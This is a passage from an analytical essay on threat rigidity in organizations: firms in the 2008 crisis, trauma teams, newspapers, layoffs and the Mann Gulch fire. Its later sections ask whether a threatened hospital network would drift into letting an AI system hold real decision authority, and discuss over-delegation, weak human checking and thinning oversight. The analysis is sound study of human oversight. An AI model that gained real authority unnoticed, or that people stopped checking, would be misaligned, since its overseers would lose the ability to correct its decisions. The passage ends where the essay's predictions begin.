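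Scientists could therefore argue freely among themselves while ministers heard too narrow a range of views. Narrow advice and centralized decisions would have needed separate remedies, since adding a skeptical virologist to SAGE would not have given a sidelined minister a say in what to do.

### Decentralized firms in the Great Recession

Aghion, Bloom, Lucking, Sadun and Van Reenen studied many more organizations in *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (2021). They used one large dataset on firms in ten OECD countries and another on business establishments in the United States. Both recorded how much power headquarters had delegated to local plant managers. A manager with a lot of delegated power might be able to hire staff or buy a machine without asking headquarters.

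They compared two predictions. On the "localist" view, local knowledge becomes more valuable in a recession because conditions are more turbulent. Suppose a company makes refrigerators at one plant and spare parts at another. When incomes fall, people repair their old refrigerators, and the manager of the parts plant sees orders rise before headquarters does. If that manager has the authority, the plant can add a shift that week. On the "centralist" view, a recession calls for painful decisions that headquarters is better able to make, since the manager of the refrigerator plant, for example, is unlikely to recommend closing it.

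The evidence favored the localist view. In the sectors that the 2008 financial crisis hit hardest, firms that had delegated more power beforehand outperformed centralized ones. Aghion and colleagues identified those sectors by how exports changed and by how durable their products were, since people can put off buying durable goods. The results also supported the localist view when turbulence was measured by how often products changed and by stock market volatility. Neither managers' fear of bankruptcy nor changes in how hard it was to coordinate explained the result.

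Firms were not assigned their structures at random, so the decentralized ones may have had better managers. Comparing sectors reduces this problem, because better managers should also help in a mild downturn. It doesn't remove the problem, since they may help more in a severe one.

Aghion and colleagues measured structure before the crisis, so their results do not show whether firms centralized during it, which is the main question for threat rigidity. A decentralized firm might have kept its plant managers in charge throughout, or it might have taken their powers away in the first month and still done better than centralized firms because it had experienced local managers to consult. The study is still good evidence that organizations benefit from having delegated authority before a crisis.

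In an earlier version, *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization and Growth in Bad Times* (2017), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues also estimated that differences in how firms were organized explained about 15% of the differences between countries in economic growth after the crisis. That estimate is much less secure than the comparison of firms, because countries also differed in their banks, government spending and much else.

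### Moving authority to the expert

An organization can make different decisions at different levels. Sutcliffe and Vogus argue that organizations cope better with adversity when they give authority to the people most likely to have the relevant knowledge. They add that this depends on those people having the training and experience to use that authority well.

*Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (LaPorte and Consolini, 1991) describes how control shifts in high-reliability organizations, which do dangerous work with very few serious accidents. Its examples include air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers. In quiet periods these organizations look like ordinary hierarchies. When the pace rises, people defer to whoever has the needed skill, even if that person has a lower rank. For certain emergencies, they switch to roles assigned and practiced in advance.

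This evidence is limited because the researchers chose organizations with good safety records and then looked for what they had in common. Organizations with poor records may defer to skilled people just as often, and ruling that out would require studying them too.

Fire services use a more formal design called the incident command system, which Californian agencies developed after the wildfires of 1970. One commander is in charge, and separate sections handle tasks such as planning, operations and supplies. Despite this central command, Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts (2001), in *The Incident Command System*, found that a fire department could use the system very flexibly. Officers added or removed parts of the structure as a fire changed, and people switched roles. Authority over a particular problem could also move to someone with the right expertise while the official ranks stayed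 the same. For example, a captain who knew about chemical spills might in effect decide how close the crews could go, although the commander still gave the order.

The commander in this arrangement keeps formal authority but temporarily lets experts make some of the decisions. This delegation is easy to reverse because nobody has to be promoted or demoted. It also leaves one person responsible for noticing when two experts want incompatible things.

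Trauma teams pass leadership back and forth even faster. Klein, Ziegert and colleagues (2006), in *Dynamic Delegation*, observed a trauma center where the senior surgeon, a surgeon in advanced training or a more junior doctor could lead a patient's treatment. Senior doctors let junior ones lead when possible. They took over when a patient was badly hurt, when the injury was unusual or when they doubted the junior doctor's ability, and then handed leadership back, sometimes within minutes.

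At the worst moments, control therefore moved up the hierarchy, as the threat-rigidity hypothesis predicts. It moved up because the most senior doctor usually knew the most about a rare injury. But Karl Weick, quoted by 't Hart and colleagues, points out that the person in authority is not necessarily the most competent to deal with a crisis. A chief executive seldom knows the most in a cyberattack, and may know less about medication records than a night pharmacist does. A study that recorded only whether authority moved up or down could not distinguish these two cases.

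Both studies describe organizations that handle emergencies every day. Firefighters and trauma surgeons know one another's skills and have practiced handing over control, while a hospital's executives may face one serious cyberattack in their careers. If the executives want authority to move to the pharmacist, they will probably have to agree on that beforehand. Neither study compares its teams' results with those of more rigid teams, so the studies are better evidence that the arrangement is possible than that it saves lives.

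### When headquarters should decide

Central control is still better for some decisions, and Aghion and colleagues say that decentralization will be unsuitable in many environments. One reason is that scarce equipment may need to be shared between sites. Suppose each of the five hospitals has six patient monitors that work without the network, and the hospitals need 12, 6, 5, 4 and 3 of them. If every site keeps its own, the first hospital is six short while six monitors sit unused at three others. The 30 monitors are exactly enough for all five hospitals, but a site manager cannot see that and may prefer to keep a few spare in case Tuesday is worse.

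Another reason is that one unit's decision can harm the rest. If two of the hospitals turn ambulances away on the same night, the other three may be overwhelmed, even if each decision made sense locally. The pandemic posed the same problem on a larger scale, because infections crossed regional boundaries and the response involved every department. In Northern Ireland, departments' independence weakened coordination, and more central control might have helped.

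It also matters when an organization centralizes. 't Hart and colleagues cite the 1973 fire at the Summerland leisure center on the Isle of Man, which killed 50 people. Barry Turner and Brian Toft, who analyzed the fire, argued that someone should have centralized decisions about such a crisis before it happened. Once the fire started, there was no time to centralize them, and the fire destroyed the means of doing so. A hospital network could likewise decide in advance that headquarters will allocate monitors and ambulances in an outage, while the wards still decide how to treat their patients.

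Such a headquarters would need more information from the wards than usual, because it cannot share out monitors without knowing who has them. It would also have to check the wards' reports, since a ward manager who expects headquarters to take spare monitors has a reason to say there are none.

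## Why threatened organizations fall back on routines

If the hospitals agreed before an attack how to share out monitors, and practiced doing it, they would have a routine: a sequence of actions that several people have learned to carry out together in a particular kind of situation. The paper forms are another routine. A nurse fills in a form, a porter carries it to the pharmacy, and the pharmacist knows which box holds the dose. (If staff consulted an AI system every day, that would become a routine too.)

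Routines are attractive under threat because they are fast, everyone already knows their part, and they are easy to defend afterward. If a prescription goes missing, a ward manager who used the standard form can point to the procedure instead of having to explain why they invented their own form.

Returning to the old forms can therefore be sensible, as the 1981 paper recognized. It would be better evidence of rigidity if staff kept using the forms after learning that the forms were failing, or if nobody looked for an alternative.

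### Regret over a failed change

People may also stick with what they know because they tend to expect more regret over a failure they caused by acting than over one they allowed by doing nothing. One explanation is that managers can more easily picture a discontinued product still selling than imagine how an untried replacement would have sold.

Zürn, Buder and Unfried (2024), in *Market disruption, innovation, and uncertainty*, tested whether threat increases this regret. They ran two experiments for the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions, each with 150 Americans. Participants read six business scenarios, three involving a threat and three an opportunity, and decided whether the firm should adopt a proposed innovation. In the first experiment, they chose the innovation in 65% of threat scenarios and 72% of opportunity scenarios. In the second, participants first rated how much they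 would regret a failed innovation, and the gap was wider, at 58% and 77%.

Participants did expect more regret under threat, and those who expected more regret innovated less. But regret explains little of the gap. Adjusting for it shrank the estimated effect of threat by only about 3%. (Multiplying the two links, from threat to regret and from regret to the decision, gives about 9%.)

Zürn and colleagues also suggest that threat changes which option looks risky. Participants judged innovation the more uncertain choice in 74% of the opportunities but only 66% of the threats. Prospect theory holds that people take more risks when facing losses, so they might do nothing if that seems riskier than innovating. This could reconcile the theory with threat rigidity, but participants still thought innovation was riskier in most threats, so a greater willingness to take risks should usually have led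 them to innovate.

The participants were members of the public deciding for imaginary firms. They had never practiced the firms' existing methods, so the experiments are better evidence of reluctance to change than of a return to habit. The experiments also compared threats only with opportunities, so part of the difference may come from opportunities making people bolder.

### New money and old methods at eight newspapers

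In 2005 Clark Gilbert published a study of how eight newspapers responded to the internet, based on 62 interviews. Gilbert distinguished resource rigidity, the failure to change where an organization puts its money and attention, from routine rigidity, the failure to change how it works. Newspapers that saw the internet as a threat put money into it, but their routines became more rigid.

Senior managers took more control of the online business, allowed less experimentation and relied on the people and skills they already had. The websites largely reproduced the printed paper. A researcher who looked only at the budgets would have seen bold investment and missed that the newsroom was still working as it did for print. The hospitals could likewise spend millions on a new records system after the attack and then configure it to require every signature on the old forms.

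The newspapers faced a threat that unfolded over years, so it was not a crisis in the sense used here. A lack of time is unlikely to explain why they kept using their old methods.

Gilbert's remedy was a separate unit for the new business. Its managers could treat the internet as an opportunity and experiment, while the parent company kept funding the unit because it felt threatened. But eight newspapers in one industry are a small basis for a general theory, and "threat" in this study combined an expected loss with a lack of control.

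### The replication in bookselling and telecoms

König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021), in *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*, tried to replicate Gilbert's findings with data that followed companies over many years. A summary by the business school ESCP, *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, identifies the cases as German book retailers and European mobile telecom companies. A single scale running from threat to opportunity could not explain what these companies did, so König and colleagues replaced it with two scales, one for whether managers expected a gain or a loss and one for how much control they thought they had.

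| What managers expected | How much control they felt | Whether spending patterns loosened |
|---|---|---|
| An imminent loss | Little | No |
| An imminent loss | A moderate amount | Yes |
| An imminent loss | A great deal | No |
| A gain on an issue they thought important | A great deal | Yes |

A plausible reason for this pattern is that a bookseller who thinks online shops are unstoppable sees no point in spending money to compete, and one who is sure customers will always want a bookshop sees no need to. Only a bookseller between these extremes has a reason to invest.

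Gilbert concluded that seeing a change as a threat was both necessary and sufficient to loosen spending. The replication contradicts both claims, because an expected gain could also loosen spending and an expected loss sometimes did not. If a threat means a likely loss over which people have little control, as Dutton and Jackson defined it, then threats did not change spending.

König and colleagues also found that routines can become rigid in a different way. At Gilbert's newspapers, methods became more rigid while the companies invested in the new business. In the replication, an expected loss and little control could make methods more rigid by preventing that investment, presumably because a team without a budget for a website can hardly learn to run one. The replication did support separate units. Its explanation for their success is that people in such a unit develop their own identity,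 which gives them a sense of control and of something to gain.

This improves on the single scale and helps explain some of the conflict between threat rigidity and prospect theory. But König and colleagues developed the new version from the same cases that had contradicted the old one, so it was bound to fit them. "Moderate" control is also loose enough to fit many cases. A fair test would measure managers' sense of control in another industry before anyone knew how they would spend their money.

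### Creativity during layoffs

If threatened people fall back on habit, they should also produce fewer new ideas. Amabile and Conti studied this at an electronics company with more than 30,000 employees. They first surveyed employees about four months before the company announced that it would cut 12% to 15% of its workforce, then surveyed new samples three more times, for a total of 754 employees.

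Employees' average rating of the creativity of their work, on a scale from 1 to 4, fell from 2.73 before the announcement to 2.35 midway through the cuts. Five months after the cuts ended, it had risen only to 2.54, although productivity had almost recovered. Between the year the cuts began and the year they ended, the workforce shrank by 15% and the inventions employees reported to the company fell by 24%, or about 11% per employee.

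Employees who expected further cuts in their departments reported less creativity, as did those whose work groups had broken up. Past cuts mattered less. This fits the idea that a threat is an expected harm, though the three measures together explained only about 4% of the variation in creativity.

Amabile and Conti proposed threat rigidity as a possible cause of the drop in creativity. Tighter control should make employees feel less free, and reliance on routines should make them see more obstacles to new ideas, such as an overemphasis on the status quo. Both changes appeared midway through the cuts. By the last survey, employees felt as free as they had at the start and reported no more obstacles than they had then, but creativity was still low, as were their ratings of how challenging their work was and how well their work groups supported them. Rigidity may therefore help explain why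 creativity fell, but the breakup of teams seems to better explain why it stayed low.

Each survey reached different people, so the results would look much the same if the most inventive employees had simply left. Managers may even have chosen them for dismissal. In *Creativity During Threat to Organizational Survival*, Halinski, Boekhorst and colleagues studied a company that cut its workforce after a major product launch failed. They distinguished incremental creativity, such as a salesperson putting a different brand on the mannequins, from radical creativity, such as a plan to close the shops and sell online. In a sample of 186, managers gave higher performance ratings to employees with incremental ideas and lower ratings to those with radical ones, and these ratings predicted who kept their jobs.

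A company that has just lost money on a radical product has a particular reason to distrust radical ideas. Halinski and colleagues therefore ran two experiments, with 410 and 565 participants, in which the threat came from either a failed innovation or a competitor's successful one. The results supported the claim that managers under threat penalize radical ideas. The evidence that they reward incremental ideas was less consistent, and this effect seemed to depend on the manager's own preferences.

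If this happens widely, rigidity could outlast the threat that caused it. Once the hospitals had dismissed everyone who kept proposing new ways of working, the remaining staff might follow the old routines for years without feeling threatened.

### Carburetor makers who improved under threat

Some threatened companies innovate more. In the late 1970s, electronic fuel injection began to replace the carburetor, the part that mixed air and fuel in a car engine. Furr and Snow (2012), in *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?*, studied the carburetor industry over twenty years and found a burst of improvement, which they called a "last gasp". They argued that firms facing a new technology are more active and inventive than the threat-rigidity hypothesis implies.

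Furr and Snow (2024), in *Technology Counteroffensive Strategies*, compared the companies that kept refining the carburetor with those that built hybrids combining it with fuel injection. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Technology Counter-Offensive! Fight Back Against Disruption*, companies that concentrated on carburetors improved them faster than before the threat. Companies that built hybrids improved their ordinary carburetors more slowly, but the hybrids performed better. Together these efforts delayed the switch to fuel injection by about a year, and about 18% of car models kept carburetors for that extra year.

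Rita McGrath, who writes about business strategy, reports that Snow's research traced last gasps partly to companies withdrawing to markets they could defend, and not to urgent spending by threatened managers. Withdrawing from the markets where an old technology performs worst can raise its average performance even if the technology itself doesn't improve. For example, if three cars with carburetors get 20, 25 and 30 miles per gallon and the first switches to fuel injection, the average for cars with carburetors rises from 25 to 27.5.

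Retreat can also be a good decision. Adner and Snow (2010) argue in *'Old' Technology Responses to 'New' Technology Threats* that staying with an old technology can be rational because some customers may still prefer it.

A company that responds to fuel injection by making a better carburetor has innovated, but by doing more of what it does best. It has not frozen under threat, yet its behavior is still consistent with a dominant response. Hybrids of the two technologies are harder to explain by threat rigidity, because their makers had to work with an unfamiliar technology. Furr and Snow (2015), in *Intergenerational Hybrids*, found that these companies used knowledge from fuel injection to improve their current products, and later made better fuel injection products. They were also more likely to survive. But these findings concern products and survival, and a company could build a hybrid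 while its engineers followed the same approval process as before.

### The Mann Gulch fire

On August 5, 1949, a crew of smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute to fires, landed in Mann Gulch, Montana. They were walking toward the Missouri River when their foreman, Wagner Dodge, saw that the fire had crossed the gulch ahead of them. He led them back up the slope and, as the fire gained on them, told them to drop their tools. He then lit a second fire in the grass in front of them and ordered them to lie down in the burned area, where the main fire would have nothing to burn. Nobody obeyed. Dodge survived in the ashes, two men escaped over the ridge, and thirteen died.

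The Mann Gulch fire looks like an illustration of threat rigidity, since Dodge improvised an escape fire while the rest of the crew fell back on the most familiar response, running away. *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (Weick, 1993) notes that people under pressure usually revert to their best-learned behavior. On that view, Dodge's escape fire "should not have happened."

But the crew had almost no time to consider it. *Mann Gulch Fire* (Rothermel, 1993) reconstructs the last 20 minutes using mathematical models of how fire spreads. It estimates that the crew turned back at about 5:45 p.m., dropped their tools at about 5:53 and reached the place where Dodge lit the escape fire at about 5:55. By its estimate, the main fire was then 50 yards behind them and could cover that distance in 15 to 30 seconds. Even a calm and open-minded person might have kept running rather than lie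 down in a fire for reasons that nobody had time to explain, and the other two survivors did escape by running.

Weick's main explanation is that the crew stopped functioning as an organization. Earlier, Dodge had gone to scout and left the crew with the second in command, who was more used to passing on orders than giving them. The men became confused and spread out. Weick argues that the order to drop their tools then took away what made them firefighters and left each man to look after himself. Once they no longer felt part of a crew, they had no reason to obey its foreman.

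Rothermel's evidence counts against part of this account. According to the official report, all the tools lay within a 100-foot circle, so the crew was still together at 5:53 and had just followed a surprising order. The crew may have broken up in the next two minutes, as Rothermel also thinks possible, but men running for their lives at different speeds will separate regardless of what they think of their foreman.

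*Error and Blame, part 1* (2015), a blog post on Weick's influence, challenges another part of his account. Weick wrote that the crew stubbornly believed it faced a "10:00 fire", one it would control by ten the next morning, and in a later article that it ignored signs to the contrary. The post points out that smokejumpers at the time called every fire they jumped on a "10:00 fire", and that the crew had already given up hope of finishing by morning, according to Weick's source, Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire*. The post also objects to blaming Dodge's leadership, since he may have had no better option.

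The post is right that the name proves little. But expecting a longer job is different from expecting to die, and both surviving crew members said the men had not been worried about their safety. One of them photographed the fire. They may not have realized that it would travel much faster once they left the trees for dry grass. The crew could have held stubbornly to a mistaken belief, but they could also have lacked the information to correct it.

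Threat rigidity therefore explains Mann Gulch only in part. Running was a dominant response, but control did not tighten around the leader, Dodge, who lost it at the critical moment. The less famous half of the 1981 model fits better, because it predicts that a group will become less cohesive when its members do not expect to overcome the threat. Only Dodge knew what the second fire was for, and this breakdown of shared understanding explains more directly why the crew refused to join him.

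Training also contributed a good deal to Dodge's idea. Weick notes that the Forest Service had four guidelines for fire emergencies: start a backfire if possible, head for a ridge where there is less to burn, turn into the fire and work through it, and don't let the fire choose where it hits you. The escape fire roughly combined all four. Knowing routines can thus help someone improvise, particularly someone as experienced as Dodge, who had served longer than anyone else on the crew. Firefighters have since learned to light escape fires, so a crew given the same order today might obey it out of habit.

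## Whether a threatened institution would hand decisions to one AI system

Consulting an AI system can become a habit too. Suppose the hospital network's managers have used one every day for two years to write rotas and summarize reports. It runs on an outside company's computers, so it still works after the cyberattack. On Monday morning the chief executive has three deputies, four hundred unread messages and a system that can summarize them in a minute. One could argue that the network's decisions will soon run through that system:

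1. Threat concentrates control in fewer people.
2. Those people consult fewer sources.
3. A trusted AI system is the fastest source they have left.
4. Their decisions therefore come to run through that system.

This conclusion is an inference. The evidence that threat concentrates control and narrows information comes from people and organizations without AI, and much of the work on how people delegate to AI is theoretical. Running decisions through an AI system can also mean different things. The system might draft a notice to patients, advise headquarters on which ward should get the spare monitors, or assign the monitors without anyone's approval. It makes the decision only in the last case, though its advice can have nearly the same effect if nobody examines it.

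The argument's first premise, that threatened institutions centralize decisions, does not always hold. The full Welsh Cabinet took part in decisions during the pandemic, and the groups in Gladstein and Reilly's business game did not centralize. Srivastava's lower-ranking participants named more colleagues when they faced a loss than when they faced a gain. If each of the first three premises held in two crises out of three, and they were independent, all three would hold in only about 30% of crises. The true figure could be higher, because a chief executive who excludes people from decisions also stops hearing from them.

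Stress may also make people more willing to accept an AI system's answer, since the Navy students who expected tear gas deferred to their partners more often. But those students were guessing, and they thought their partners were people.

### Whether AI moves decisions to headquarters

AI might centralize decisions even without a threat. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, begin with the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central planner can run an economy well, because much of the necessary knowledge is local and hard to put into words. A café manager knows what the neighborhood likes to eat, and headquarters cannot easily find out. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think powerful AI weakens this argument because it can record knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads and lets headquarters process far more of it.

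Their model compares central with local ownership of the assets, which determines who controls them. Let λ be the factor by which a local manager's effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs the units together. Let α be the share of the effort's value that the manager could still produce without headquarters. If there are N units and headquarters can keep track of K of them, central control is certain to be better when

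λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1)).

Take the five hospitals, and suppose α is 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of only two hospitals, coordination has to make a manager's effort more than 3.25 times as valuable. If an AI system lets headquarters keep track of all five, 1.3 times is enough. (The formula assumes that headquarters can obtain the local knowledge. If it can't, the model favors local control.)

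Some of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence is about computers replacing local judgment. In the 1980s, the Mrs. Fields cookie chain used a system at headquarters to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. But this was long before modern AI, and the chain was not in a crisis. Much of the rest is about the growth of large firms, such as the four largest US retailers, which held less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and now hold over 40%. A giant retailer could still let its store managers choose their own stock, so these figures are weak evidence about who decides inside a firm. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave testing whether firms that adopt AI become more centralized to future research.

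They also concede that local decisions may be better in turbulent periods, when people need to react quickly to local information. This agrees with the finding that decentralized firms did better in the sectors that the 2008 financial crisis hit hardest. A threatened institution might therefore use AI to centralize decisions when centralizing helps least.

Staff would also have to share what they know. *Hivemind* (2026) describes a system that lets employees' AI agents search one another's records. It cites an objection from the management scholars Nonaka and von Krogh that people share this kind of know-how only when they trust one another, and that technology cannot replace that trust. For example, a ward manager who hides two spare monitors from headquarters can also hide them from its AI system.

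Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that AI can also move knowledge from the center to local people. For example, it could give a local restaurant owner the marketing and supply expertise that a chain has at its headquarters. If AI spreads as widely as the internet did, large organizations will not have it to themselves. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched the performance of teams without it. This supports the claim that AI makes local people more capable, but it also suggests a new way for information to narrow, because people who can work without a team have less reason to consult one.

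*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) presents a model in which AI removes layers of management, so that each remaining manager supervises more people. With 1,000 front-line workers, three layers would require each manager to supervise 10 people, and two layers about 32. This flatter hierarchy could be more or less centralized, because managers with 32 people each might let them decide more for themselves or might pass on instructions from a central system. *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (2026) describes how a firm could come to rely on central instructions by training its staff to carry out an AI system's decisions instead of making their own. Both works are theoretical and do not measure who makes decisions.

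*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports signs that AI spreads within firms both from the top down and from the bottom up. Workers sometimes use AI in firms that have not adopted it, and firms sometimes adopt it without their workers using it.

### Whether leaders would turn to AI first

An AI system could help an overloaded office. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, lists four uses: sorting incoming cases, proposing options, condensing long documents and testing what would happen to a plan if circumstances changed. A chief executive who can read only fifty of four hundred messages would benefit from all four uses.

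Leaders in a hurry tend to consult people they know, and many executives have little experience with AI. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter did not use it at all. Use has probably grown since, but an executive who asks an AI system a few questions a week may still phone a colleague first in an emergency.

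But that colleague may have asked an AI system. SDA Bocconi, an Italian business school, cites a 2025 report by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, which found that more than half of workers used AI without telling their employers. A chief executive who has never used the system could therefore depend on it through three deputies who do, while believing they were three separate sources.

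AI may also be less reliable in an unfamiliar crisis. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that machine-learning systems can fail in rare situations for which they have little data, but expect this weakness to shrink. Even a far better system could not identify which wards had working monitors unless someone had recorded it.

AI's part in drafting is easier to document than its part in decisions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude, the AI company Anthropic's own system, wrote over 90% of the company's code in September, but we cannot infer from this who chose what to build. Bonney and colleagues found that 66% of firms used AI to help people with tasks, a category that ranges from checking spelling to recommending a merger.

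Anthropic also let a language model make every key decision for a small online shop in a 2025 experiment called Project Vend. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the shop failed to make a profit and that some of the model's choices were comically bad. Models have improved greatly since then. Even with a current model, though, a shop that nobody was threatening would be weak evidence about a hospital under attack.

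According to *AI and Its Discontents*, an opinion article in Dispatches, President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred Anthropic from government contracts in February 2026 after the company refused to let the government use its AI for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. The dispute does not show that officials had handed their own decisions to AI, although such weapons would make decisions themselves. The article adds that other companies, notably OpenAI, quickly offered to do what Anthropic would not, so the government was not tied to a single supplier.

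To test the whole argument, researchers would need records from an emergency showing which options leaders saw, who or what had prepared those options, and how often leaders chose something else. An inquiry like Britain's into the pandemic could collect these records if officials had saved their exchanges with the AI system.

### Formal and real authority

A chief executive who relies on the AI system and still signs every decision keeps formal authority but, like the police commander at Heysel, may lack real authority. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew this distinction in 1997. A manager who knows less than a subordinate will often approve whatever the subordinate proposes, which gives the subordinate real authority. Aghion and Tirole argued that overload and urgency shift real authority to subordinates, and a crisis usually brings both.

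For example, suppose the chief executive normally makes 20 decisions a day and has time to study 10 of them. Once ward managers must phone headquarters, 80 decisions arrive each day, but the chief executive can still study only 10. The new rule gives the chief executive formal authority over 60 more decisions but no more real authority. Whoever recommends what to do about the other 70, whether a deputy or an AI system, largely controls them.

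Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, applies this distinction to AI. A system that proposes the options and describes the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers make the final decision. The chief executive might think carefully about whether to close one emergency department or two, but never learn that a neighboring network had offered to take the ambulances.

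An institution could hand decisions to an AI system even if the system does not want power. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) has no interest in gaining authority for its own sake, and that control moves to whoever designs and configures it. If the head of IT once set the system to rank options by cost, that setting will affect later decisions even if everyone making them has forgotten it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) is more cautious, suggesting that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda but may still behave in ways people did not intend.

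The hospitals can change only some of these settings. The vendor trained the system toward goals such as honesty and avoiding harm before selling it, and customers cannot undo that training. Park tested how much such training limits a system's advice, using 20 decisions with two options each. The tests covered OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, and two versions of Meta's Llama, one from before the training and one from after. Training made Llama substantially less able to change its recommendation, even when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. GPT and Claude were about as rigid as the trained Llama, or more so.

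Park's model may explain why some recommendations are so hard to change. It uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. If a system recommends one of two options 90% of the time, its answers must move a distance of 0.51 to become evenly split. The distance is 1.61 if it recommends that option 99% of the time, and 2.76 at 99.9%. A system that almost always recommends keeping emergency departments open could therefore be very hard to move, even on a night when closing them is right.

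This looks like a dominant response in the adviser, although it comes from training rather than threat. It could also protect the hospitals. A system that kept recommending honesty would be useful if a panicking executive wanted to hide the breach from patients.

### Following advice to save effort

Staff could check the system's advice, but checking takes effort. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) considers a worker who can do a task or delegate it to AI. ("Jagged" means that the AI does well on some tasks and badly on others that look similar.) Delegating is worth 1 − E/q to the organization, where E is the AI's average error and q is the error at which delegating stops being worthwhile. The worker also saves effort worth c, and so keeps delegating until the error reaches q × (1 + c). If q is 10 and c is 0.25, the organization wants the worker to stop at an average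 error of 10, but the worker continues until it reaches 12.5.

A crisis could widen this gap. Mistakes do more harm, so q might fall to 5, while exhausted staff value the saved effort more, so c might rise to 1. The organization would then want delegation to stop at an error of 5, but workers would continue until the error reached 10. But if the outage makes it much harder for the hospitals to work without AI, q could rise instead, and more delegation would be the right choice.

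Gans also explains why an organization might overestimate its AI system. If a bridge has equal numbers of 2-meter and 8-meter spans, the average span is 5 meters. But someone crossing it covers 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 meters. If the long spans represent areas where the AI is weak, a test that samples every area equally will make it look more reliable than it is in daily use.

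People who keep the final decision can also rely on AI too much. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models how they may follow its advice even when their own judgment would be more accurate, because the improvement isn't worth the effort. Suppose a pharmacist would be right 95% of the time and the AI is right 93% of the time. The pharmacist might still accept the AI's answer to avoid spending twenty minutes on each prescription. But those two percentage points matter more when a mistake could kill someone. Under this model, people will therefore check less in a crisis only if the time and effort of checking grow faster than the harm from mistakes.

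The effect also depends on how well people check the AI's work. In the model from *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), AI can improve the work of people who check reliably, while people who check poorly delegate too much and do worse. Better AI may not solve this. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that vigilance can become harder to reward as AI becomes more reliable. This is presumably because careful and careless checkers get the same results on most days. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) offers some evidence beyond these models, citing studies in which people made less effort when the AI's predictions were confident.

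Constriction of control would make checking even harder because fewer people would be left to do it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* stresses the need to learn how many AI agents one expert can oversee without becoming too tired or making too many errors. If only three deputies were left to do the checking, they could easily have more agents to oversee than they could handle on the first morning of a crisis.

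An organization can guard against over-delegation by planning ahead. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) cites a model in which a firm holds back from using a better AI system because its staff would then have less reason to develop their own judgment. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) proposes giving the AI's recommendation a weight between 0 and 1, based mainly on the AI's record and the risks involved rather than the AI's stated confidence. If the hospitals' usual plan is to transfer 20 patients and the AI recommends 40, a weight of 0.25 would mean transferring 25.

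In Dixon's simulations, a policy that kept adjusting this weight did best in most conditions, but when the AI was persistently poor, falling back quickly on the usual method worked better. Adjusting the weight is sensible for decisions about quantities, but less useful for deciding whether to close an emergency department, which is a yes-or-no choice. In a new kind of attack, the hospitals would also have little relevant record on which to base the weight.

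### The dispute among AI leaders

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about handing decisions to AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, provided this can be done safely. In February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that people would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI, but also that they would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

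Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without substantially changing what they build. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

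Mills's sources inside Anthropic were unnamed, and the companies compete with one another, so each leader's on-the-record statements are better evidence of their views than other people's accounts. Those statements differ less than one would expect from the headlines. Amodei distinguishes between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug, and all of these companies are building AI to complete more tasks.

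The distinction between performing a task and governing is useful but hard to maintain in practice. Rescheduling 300 canceled appointments is a task, while choosing which emergency department to close is much closer to governing. Ranking patients for transfer falls between the two. If headquarters accepts the ranking every time, the AI in effect decides who moves, even though nobody agreed to give it that decision.

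Altman described a similar scenario in July 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025). AI becomes so embedded in society that people have to rely on it without really understanding it, and society goes off course even though nobody meant any harm. People could lose real authority this way without a crisis, even while keeping all their formal authority.

According to Mills, Amodei said in February that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be necessary to defend democracy if adversaries deployed them first. A country that copied its enemy's weapons after careful study would be delegating decisions to AI under threat, but it would not be showing threat rigidity, because it would not have restricted its information or fallen back on habit.

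### Three predictions from the 1981 model

We can extend the 1981 model to AI by treating the use of an AI system as a routine. The following predictions are inferences, not findings.

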